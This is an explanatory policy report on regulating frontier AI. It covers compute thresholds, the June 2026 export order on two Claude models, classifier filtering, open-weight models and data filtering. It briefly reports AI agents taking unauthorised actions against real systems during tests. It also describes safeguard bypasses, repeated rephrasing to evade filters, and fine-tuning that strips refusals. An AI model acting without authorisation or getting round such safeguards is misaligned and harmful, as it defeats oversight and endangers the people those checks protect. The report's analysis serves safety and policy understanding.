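| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above $500 million annual revenue for the heaviest duties | In force |
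| New York RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above $500 million annual revenue | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act | Has trained a frontier model | Above $500 million annual revenue | Split into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act | Above 10²⁶ operations | Two tiers, based on revenue and AI spending | Not passed; Trahan is rewriting it |

The executive branch has acted without such a statute. It issued the export order on two AI models in June, and in August ARI wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. With a statutory threshold, even a flawed one, a company can at least know in advance whether the rules apply to it.

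### Is a model a sensible thing to regulate?

Wang and colleagues think that a general-purpose model is usually not a good target for regulation. Programs that choose job applicants, borrowers or tenants all make decisions about people, so the same principles of fairness and privacy suit all of them. A general-purpose model can also write children's stories, draft contracts and correct code, and each of these uses raises different problems. The uses share only the model's technical properties, such as its size and training compute. Rules based on those properties tend to be broad and shallow because they don't address the particular circumstances that make a use dangerous.

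General-purpose models are also harder to test. A bank can test a program that predicts loan defaults by running it on past loans whose outcomes it knows. The developer of a language model has no comparable set of known outcomes. It can give the model multiple-choice questions about law, but a good score is only weak evidence of how the model will handle a particular firm's contracts, with that firm's instructions and staff.

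Wang and colleagues also expect companies to design around technical rules. EU law put strict controls on crops altered with recombinant DNA, a method of joining genetic material from different sources. Seed producers turned to causing random mutations with chemicals and radiation, and obtained commercially useful traits without falling under the same rules. A compute threshold could similarly encourage developers to train models just below it.

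Their worry that a compute threshold might catch harmless programs such as climate models is a weaker example. The European and Californian thresholds apply only to general-purpose or foundation models, and a program that only simulates the climate is neither.

Wang and colleagues would still allow technical triggers as a last resort if rules about uses are impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the rule's benefits outweigh its costs. They discuss biological weapons and loss of control over AI as risks that might justify such rules. The frontier laws mostly address these same risks, so the two sides are closer than they first appear. Wang and colleagues' criticism applies more strongly to the basic European duties, which cover every general-purpose model, than to the rules for the most capable ones.

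Defenders of model rules point out that some risks exist before anyone has chosen a use. Schwab and colleagues argue that training determines a model's dangerous capabilities, that every product built on the model inherits them, and that nobody can see them by examining a single product. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each described AI agents that had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people during tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. A law regulating customers' uses would not have covered these events, because no customer was involved.

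Few governments outside the EU have acted on this argument. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China, and found that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. The prohibitions they found target a system's uses nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so enforcement generally has to wait until someone causes harm.

### Regulating the large developer

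Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies that meet a test, such as a level of annual spending on advanced general-purpose AI, rather than basing regulation mainly on models or uses. Their sample wording sets the threshold at $1 billion a year, but only as an illustration. They wrote the proposal before Ball joined the White House as an adviser on AI.

Supporters of regulating developers compare AI with banking and medicines. Once a drug has left the factory, the manufacturer rarely does anything that makes it more dangerous, so regulators can approve one drug at a time. A bank can quickly turn a safe product into a risky one by managing its business badly, so regulators supervise the whole bank. On this view, a frontier developer is more like a bank because it changes its models after release, uses them internally, and could lose valuable secrets to a thief or a disloyal employee.

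A rule about individual models would not cover some of these dangers. A company could run hundreds of small models together, each below the compute threshold. It could also have one model that is good at acting independently and a weaker one that knows dangerous biology, which might be much more dangerous in combination. Supervising the company also removes the need to define a "new" model. The company could regularly report any major capabilities it has discovered, whether they came from a new model or a change to an old one.

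Ball and Ramakrishnan are especially critical of broad rules about uses. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that influence decisions about jobs, loans and other services. It defined a decision so loosely that an employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. The bill is easy to criticize, since a better draft could have covered only the final hiring decision. But it shows how a law meant for a few dangerous uses can also cover harmless ones when the technology is widely used.

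A company might try to avoid a spending trigger by splitting into several smaller firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies operate at the frontier that such a split would be obvious. This seems right for now. They also accept that their trigger could be combined with a model threshold, which is roughly what California did.

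### A biased recruitment tool and a model that can hack

Suppose an employer uses a general-purpose model to rank job applicants, and the model marks down people with gaps in their employment history, many of whom are mothers returning to work. Rules about uses handle this well because an inspector can examine the employer's instructions, compare the applicants with the ranking, and order the employer to stop. Discrimination law already covers much of the harm, and the European rules on high-risk uses will add duties that apply before anyone is rejected.

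The model's developer could run general tests for bias, but it doesn't know the job, the applicants or what the employer typed. Its documentation might warn the employer, but that helps only to a limited extent. Rules for large developers achieve even less, since the employer isn't a large developer and unfair rankings fall far below the threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

Suppose a developer trains a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs to exploit them. A rule about uses can prohibit attacks with these programs, which are already illegal. But the attacker may be anonymous or abroad, and security firms ask the model for much the same work for legitimate purposes. Authorities could usually apply the law only after an attack had done harm, such as the loss of a hospital's records.

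A model rule has an advantage here because it can require the developer to look for this ability before release, limit who may use it, and protect the model from theft. A rule for large developers can do the same and also cover what the company does with the model internally. The leak of the tool behind WannaCry, for example, was an organisation's failure that a rule about training compute would not have prevented.

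Biological weapons fall between these two cases. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker with good advice from a model would still need biological materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Governments can therefore screen orders for dangerous DNA and license laboratories, whatever software the customer used. A hacker needs no laboratory, so governments have fewer chances to stop an attack after the model has been used, and controls on the model or its developer matter more.

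Those controls work only while few companies have such models. An efficient model from a smaller developer could fall below both the compute and spending thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer if highly dangerous capabilities spread beyond the largest companies. Restricting who may possess a powerful model might then become necessary, but it would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They more confidently support using the most capable models to help protect hospitals, power grids and other essential systems against attack. For software, that largely means finding and fixing flaws before attackers can exploit them.

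## The June 2026 export order on two Claude models

In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, launched Project Glasswing, which gave defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The partners ran or protected important software and could use the model to repair flaws before attackers found them. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* puts their number at roughly fifty. Anthropic hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. In June it decided that the safeguards were reliable enough and went ahead with the release. The US government intervened three days later.

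### Three weeks in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5 went on sale to the public, with filters that divert risky requests to an older model. Claude Mythos 5 came without the filters against hacking, and only Glasswing partners could use it. The government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to a person close to the company cited in Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

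Researchers at Amazon then reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and officials learned of it. Accounts of what happened next differ. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, says Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein (2026) presents both this account and Anthropic's in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", as Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says the government had given it only verbal evidence.

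The order arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to obtain an individual licence before supplying either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, unless they were permanent residents. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so that evening it switched off both models for every customer but kept its older models available.

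By Sunday more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the government to relent. Anthropic's technical staff went to the Commerce Department on Monday to negotiate. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. A customer sued on 23 June.

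On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to a list of "trusted partners". The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Foreign employees of these organizations and of Anthropic could also use the model. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

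In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick's letter "reserves the right to reevaluate" the decision if the company breaks its commitments or circumstances change, according to Frenkel and Swanson's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*.

### A licence for every foreign user

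Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. The Commerce Department had already used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

He gave two legal grounds. The first was a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for the second ground, but the law firm knows of no precedent for using it to require a licence for all foreigners worldwide.

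A licence requirement works fairly well for goods. A manufacturer that wants to sell pressure sensors to a factory in Malaysia knows the factory's name, address and order size, and officials can check those details before the sensors ship. Even for hacking tools, officials expected only about 120 shipments a year to need a licence.

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If even one in a hundred was a foreigner who applied for a licence, the Commerce Department would have had millions of applications to decide. Many users never deal with Anthropic directly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns its clients that a company may have built the model into its sales software, its programming tools or an automated agent. Requests from these programs reach Anthropic through the company's account,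 and the person behind a request could be an American in Ohio or a colleague in Toronto. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued, has employees in Canada.

It is also doubtful that these users were receiving an export. Export law covers transfers of technical knowledge, including transfers to foreigners inside the United States, which it calls *deemed exports*. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might want to control: the model's weights (its trained parameters), its answers, and access to the running model.

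The weights fit the law best, because anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so a control on them alone would mostly have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have been needed to fix the safeguards. The models' answers are a more plausible target, since instructions for a cyberattack could count as controlled technology, but the letter named the models and did not specify any dangerous answers.

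Access to a model fits the legal definition of an export least well. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised companies that using software remotely is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that giving a foreigner in the United States a program's runnable object code is not a deemed export, although an engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees neither its object code nor its source code.

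The department's best reply is probably to cite the risk of *distillation*, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But distillation takes far more questions than any ordinary user asks, so the risk would justify limits on suspicious accounts much more easily than a ban on foreigners.

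The order was effective as a shutdown. Two of the most capable AI models became unavailable within hours of a letter, whereas users had copied the encryption program PGP around the world before prosecutors could do much about it. The models could be shut down so quickly because Anthropic kept the only authorised copies on computers it controlled. But the government could not withdraw them from foreign spies while leaving them available to everyone else.

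### What the reported bypass proved

The government feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. Sacks said the reported bypass made a cyber weapon operable. If he was right, waiting for a court or a new statute would have been reckless, because an intelligence service could have done lasting damage in a weekend. But the government has not published the evidence for his claim.

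Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 found in Amazon's report. Fable 5 had also demonstrated how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model that Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The bypass therefore unlocked no capability unique to Fable 5. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time.

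Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal to lose, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public. But its claims are specific, and a competitor could have exposed them if they were false. They are good evidence that this particular finding was minor, though weaker evidence about the next one. In a short test before the launch, the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a *universal* bypass, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find one. The government therefore had reason to worry about Fable 5, but the Amazon report was a poor reason to recall it.

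Anthropic also argued that recalling models over any narrow bypass would stop every developer from releasing new ones, because all known safeguards have such bypasses. It has since begun drafting a scale for the severity of bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft rates bypasses by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work they take to use, and how easily someone else could discover them. The Amazon finding would score very low on the first measure. A scale written by the companies will need outside scrutiny, but officials could at least use it to say in advance what score would lead to a recall.

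Politics made the government's motives harder to judge. In March, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar orders against other models with comparable hacking abilities. Suspicion that the security concern was a pretext is hard to dispel because the order came in a private letter without published criteria, though none of this shows that the suspicion is correct.

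Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but it wanted Congress to create a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". None of the federal bills has yet put such a process into law.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the letter at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said it rested on the department's own assessment of the risk and did not need the review by other departments that licence applications go through. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers can voluntarily show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told another member that developers now know his agency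 has "tools at our disposal" if they do not. Because officials can back this scheme with a sudden worldwide shutdown, it is not fully voluntary.

### Filtering requests inside one model

Anthropic tries to separate dangerous uses of its models from ordinary ones, which the export order could not do. It runs *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that examine requests and answers for signs of misuse. In June, when a classifier detected a risky request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead of Fable 5, and the user received a notice. This *fallback* inconveniences an innocent user less than a refusal would, because Opus 4.8 is still a capable model.

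Because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter can flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose users send 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a filter detects 99 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It stops 99 harmful requests and misses one, but it also stops 9,999 harmless ones (1 per cent of 999,900). Only about one flagged request in a hundred is harmful, so the company would be wrong to treat everyone it flags as a criminal.

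A developer can make the filter more or less cautious. These settings are invented too:

| Filter setting | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 90 | 10 | About 1,000 |
| 99% detection, 1% false alarms | 99 | 1 | 9,999 |
| 99.9% detection, 5% false alarms | 99.9 on average | 0.1 on average | 49,995 |

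Moving from the first setting to the second stops nine more harmful requests and blocks about 1,000 harmless ones for each. Moving from the second to the third blocks about 44,000 harmless requests for each additional harmful one stopped. Whether that is justified depends on the harm. Blocking so many harmless requests would be absurd to prevent a rude poem, but perhaps easily justified to stop a request that could help start an epidemic.

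Anthropic set Fable 5's filter to block some requests that are probably harmless. The company calls this band a *safety margin*, and it is meant to ensure that someone who gets slightly past the filter still reaches nothing dangerous. Anthropic believes Amazon's researchers got only as far as this margin. At launch, fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so this figure can't be compared directly with the false-alarm rates in the table. The filter that Anthropic added after the order, as part of settling the dispute, flags more harmless requests during routine programming.

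Attackers can also keep rephrasing a request until one version gets through. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But they would also set off dozens of alarms, which few ordinary users do. Anthropic therefore keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days, including that of business customers, and looks for patterns across many requests. This helps to catch attackers who use a single account, but it leaves everyone else with somewhat less privacy.

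Filters on biology requests can be too broad at first. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapists use such shells to deliver treatments, but the same skill might help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, even though many are harmless, such as most questions people ask about their blood tests.

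In August Anthropic retrained the filter with more detailed rules about harmless uses. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent in the company's testing. Patients and students benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, because a request from a drug company can look like one from a poisoner. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

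Better engineering can reduce false alarms further. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a two-stage filter in Claude Opus 5, a later model. A quick check examines the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second check. In the invented example, a second check that cleared nine out of ten false alarms would reduce them from 9,999 to about 1,000. But no filter can detect an intention that the words of a request do not reveal, so in those cases a developer has to know who is asking.

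### Who picks the customers

Project Glasswing addresses that question by vetting organisations before they receive the model. A power company with a security team can ask Mythos 5 to search the company's software for flaws, a request that Fable 5 would probably divert. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first because the government was relying on the list of vetted customers to prevent misuse.

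A short list leaves many defenders out. While Anthropic was still limiting Mythos to about fifty organisations, OpenAI gave thousands of vetted defenders access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a slightly less capable model. The Next Web presents the wider release as an implicit argument that protecting a few large customers leaves most critical infrastructure exposed. This is a good argument because a small hospital can be as attractive to an extortionist as a bank and usually has fewer engineers. But each extra customer adds employees who might misuse their access and passwords that someone might steal.

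Until June, developers mostly chose their own customers. Then the government asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners whose names OpenAI had shared with officials. OpenAI complied but said it did not "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but told his followers, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers" (Reuters, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

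OpenAI also staged its next major release. In September it announced that GPT-6 Astra would go first to a limited set of organisations and then, within days, to paying ChatGPT users. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI planned to loosen the safeguards for defenders through a separate programme.

Neither companies nor governments are ideal judges of who should have access. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that companies may understand the technology better than governments do, but their commercial interests don't always match the public's. A developer may be tempted to approve its largest customers first, while a government may favour companies that support it or punish one that has refused it something. Published criteria and a right of appeal would limit both dangers, whoever made the first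 decision, but the list of 26 June came with neither.

### Allies on the wrong side of the list

The partial return of Mythos 5 restored access only for American organisations. A French engineer at a listed American company could use the model again, but staff at a French electricity supplier could not. Anthropic had planned to extend Glasswing to 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. After the order ended, it could continue that expansion, but in consultation with the US government.

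According to German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, the EU had negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency in early June, shortly before the order. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that on 1 July a European Commission spokesman still hoped to "intensify" talks with Anthropic about access to the model. In the meantime, the EU had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. The spokesman added that European legislation was not up for negotiation. An official from the United Arab Emirates asked the United States to include trusted partners in designing such export controls instead of imposing them.

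The American government has a reasonable case for caution, since each additional country with access is another place where a hostile service might obtain it. But countries share software, so if a European supplier can't find a flaw in a program that American hospitals also use, those hospitals remain exposed too. The United States also needs its allies for the chips that run the models, because companies in the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea supply essential equipment and components. In late June the EU and several European governments joined an American effort to secure these supplies, even though the United States was restricting their access to its most capable models.

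The German Marshall Fund proposes a transatlantic working group to settle such disputes, because the existing export control groups decide by consensus and update their lists too slowly for AI. Some governments are making other arrangements. An executive at Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, told Axios that these governments will work with American companies where they can and "build around what we can't". They can also buy from Chinese developers, whose models are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon but reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, and cannot be switched off by a US export order.

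## Open-weight models: control after the model has been copied

In June 2026, while the US government was deciding who could use Fable 5, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, which anyone could download and run. A letter to Z.ai could not have switched the model off, because the company could remove the files from its own website but not from other people's computers.

### What a developer gives up

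A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer filter requests, ban customers, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that this loss is permanent. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such releases one-directional, meaning that a developer can open a closed model later but can't recall weights it has already published.

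The developer also cannot see what people do with downloaded copies of its model. If a scammer uses one to write fraudulent emails, investigators may find the emails but not know which model wrote them.

The remaining safeguards are those inside the weights. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this training mostly changes how a model responds and leaves its knowledge in place. Anyone with the weights can weaken the refusals by training the model further, which is called *fine-tuning*. One skilled person can do this and share the altered copy with thousands of unskilled people. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which this happened after a model was fine-tuned on ordinary, harmless data. If the developer publishes a fix, it helps only users who choose to install it.

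Tse and colleagues think the risk of misuse of the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and altering these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. That is partly reassuring, but using one is getting cheap. AISI put the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being Chinese open models. Those figures use the developers' advertised prices for hosted access, which a developer can monitor, so a criminal who wanted privacy would have to rent or buy the machines.

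### Four months or seven

How long does it take for an open model to match the best closed one? The answer depends on the test.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared models on a single score that combines many benchmarks. For each day, its researchers measured how long it had been since the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open model. This test is generous to open models, because it counts one as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of resampled versions of the data. When the researchers required the open model's actual score to be higher, the gap grew to six months.

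Open models may lag closed ones by even longer than six months. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that the leading closed developers sometimes hold back their best models.

AISI's July 2026 tests measured only hacking. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on 70 short tasks that ranged in difficulty from a technically minded beginner's level to that of someone with ten years' experience. AISI also tested models on simulated company networks. On one that requires 32 steps to take over, about 20 hours' work for a human expert, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The simulated networks had no defenders fighting back, so neither result shows how the models would do against a well-guarded bank.

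| Measurement | What the researchers compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Combined score on many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attacks, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Combined hacking score, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings. The trend is unclear. AISI found that open models lagged by six to ten months in hacking for most of 2025, so by its tests they have been catching up. On Epoch AI's general score, the lag was about three months before October 2025, so by that measure they have slipped back slightly.

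When the frontier moves quickly, a lag of months can also mean a large difference in ability. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that the British and American institutes then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

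### Why secrecy only buys time

Even if every developer kept its weights secret and no one stole them, dangerous abilities would still spread, because the cost of training a model to any given level of capability keeps falling.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, bases her essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* on this point. Training the world's best model costs more each year, but training one that only matches last year's best costs much less. A government can track the most advanced models by watching the few companies with enormous data centres. But to restrict access to a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, it has to watch more and more people as the cost of training a model with that ability falls.

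A rough calculation shows how fast this can happen. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. If a training run costs C₀ today and nothing else changes, the cost of matching it after t months is:

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/8)

A $100 million run would then cost $12.5 million to match after two years and about $1.6 million after four, before counting cheaper chips. The estimate is uncertain. A plausible halving time is five to 14 months, which puts the cost after two years between $3.6 million and $30 million.

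Recent models fit the pattern. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150 and estimates that its training took roughly 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, though it labels that estimate speculative. Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, scored 148 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth as many. Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek's V3 both fall below the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and DeepSeek V4-Pro falls just below it, at 9.7 × 10²⁴.

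Toner asks readers to imagine that building a bomb took less uranium every year. Inspectors could cope at first, but eventually they would have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Nuclear technology has not developed this way, which is a large part of why safeguards have stayed bearable.

### Leaving dangerous subjects out of the training data

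If users can remove a model's refusals, a developer might instead publish a model that never learned the dangerous subject. This would in effect make a general technology slightly narrower before its release.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering text about biological threats out of the training data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on all the text. For the others, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms common in writing about biological threats. In some versions, a small classifier then checked whether the flagged documents were about the unwanted topics. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, a little over 8 per cent of the main collection. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation required.

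The researchers tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent, against 25 per cent for guessing, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer without reading them. They also added a harder format in which the model could not compare the options. The filtered models did about as well as chance in this format, but showed no noticeable loss in general knowledge, common sense, or school and college biology.

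The filtered models also resisted hostile fine-tuning for longer. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within several hundred steps, while the filtered models withstood 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the missing biology. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly undid the other safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

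O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many, since anyone who can run a hundred can probably run more. They hope the difficulty of collecting the right text will be a greater obstacle. The question set and its accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to produce, and text about real weapons should be harder to assemble.

A bigger weakness is that filtered models can still use harmful information supplied to them. They did well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. A second safeguard, which scrambles the model's processing of harmful material, helped, but no combination they tried withstood every attack. The researchers reply that the model adds little in this case, because someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves. That is fair for a single fact but less convincing for a long task, where a capable model could explain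 and connect many passages that a novice would not understand.

Filtering also works better for some subjects than others. Weapons biology appears in a small share of documents, so a developer can remove it. Filtering toxic language has worked less well in other studies, perhaps because a model needs no special knowledge to produce it. Hacking looks harder still to filter, because a model learns to find flaws largely by learning to program, and removing that ability would destroy most of the model's commercial value. Even in biology, the filtered model might be a poor assistant for a vaccine laboratory, since virology overlapped so much with the removed material that the researchers left it out of their test of harmless knowledge.

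Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, so a model could still learn from the rest of a harmless article that contained two risky sentences. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about a seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents instead made that fraction about one-thirtieth.

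Encouragingly, the effect grew with model size, and filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions. But 1.8 billion parameters is far fewer than the 671 billion in DeepSeek's V3, and nobody has shown that the trend continues that far. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists resistance to tampering as a research problem. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats data filtering as one of several kinds of safeguard, alongside changes to training, evaluation, deployment and later monitoring.

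### Using the delay

Toner proposes treating the gap between closed and open models as an *adaptation buffer*, a limited period in which everyone knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had similarly argued that restrictions block beneficial uses and become less feasible as the number of developers grows.

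At the measured lags, defenders have little time to repair flaws before open models can find them. Suppose a closed model learns to find a new kind of software flaw. A supplier with access to the model needs two months to find and repair the flaws in its own product, and a hospital then needs four more to test the repair on its equipment and install it. If open models catch up after seven months, the hospital finishes with a month to spare, but if they catch up after four, it is exposed for two months. Open developers could close that gap by waiting two months longer to release their models, or the hospital could test faster.

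The hospital's real position may be worse, because attackers can learn from a published repair where the flaw was. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. With open models that can do this, the lag between models would no longer protect the hospital, and the danger could start in the second month, when the supplier publishes its repair.

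AISI also cautions that its figures don't predict when open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The next lag could be longer, or it could be much shorter if someone stole the weights, or found a way to make models already in circulation better at hacking, a possibility Toner raises herself.

She suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay open releases of models with new abilities, and researchers can get better at forecasting which abilities are coming, so that preparation starts earlier. She doesn't promise that this will be enough if AI advances very fast, or offer it as an answer to AI systems that escape human control.

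In biology, a few months is too short to prepare. One control on Toner's list of preparations already exists, but the others include vaccines that work against many strains, stocks of protective equipment and better disease monitoring, all of which take years to build.

### Checking DNA orders

Even with advice from an open model, someone making a virus may need to order DNA. Companies that sell it can compare each requested sequence with databases of dangerous organisms and toxins, and check who the customer is.

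The companies do most of this screening voluntarily. Members of the main industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, have agreed on a common procedure. They are usually said to hold about 80 per cent of the world market, so a customer turned away by one of them might still find a supplier that doesn't check.

The United States has regulated screening through conditions on federal funding. A 2024 White House framework told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen orders. It set the minimum sequence length for screening at 200 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, and scheduled a reduction to 50 in October 2026. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025. At the start of 2026, neither the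 United States nor the EU had a general legal duty to screen, so whether a private buyer's order was screened depended on the supplier's own policy.

Screening software also has to recognise harmful proteins that AI tools have redesigned. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere published a study in *Science* of how well it does this. They did not make any of the proteins. Some of the screening programs missed many of the redesigned versions. The researchers warned the developers before publishing. After an update, most of the programs did much better, and on average they caught about 97 per cent of the versions judged most likely to work.

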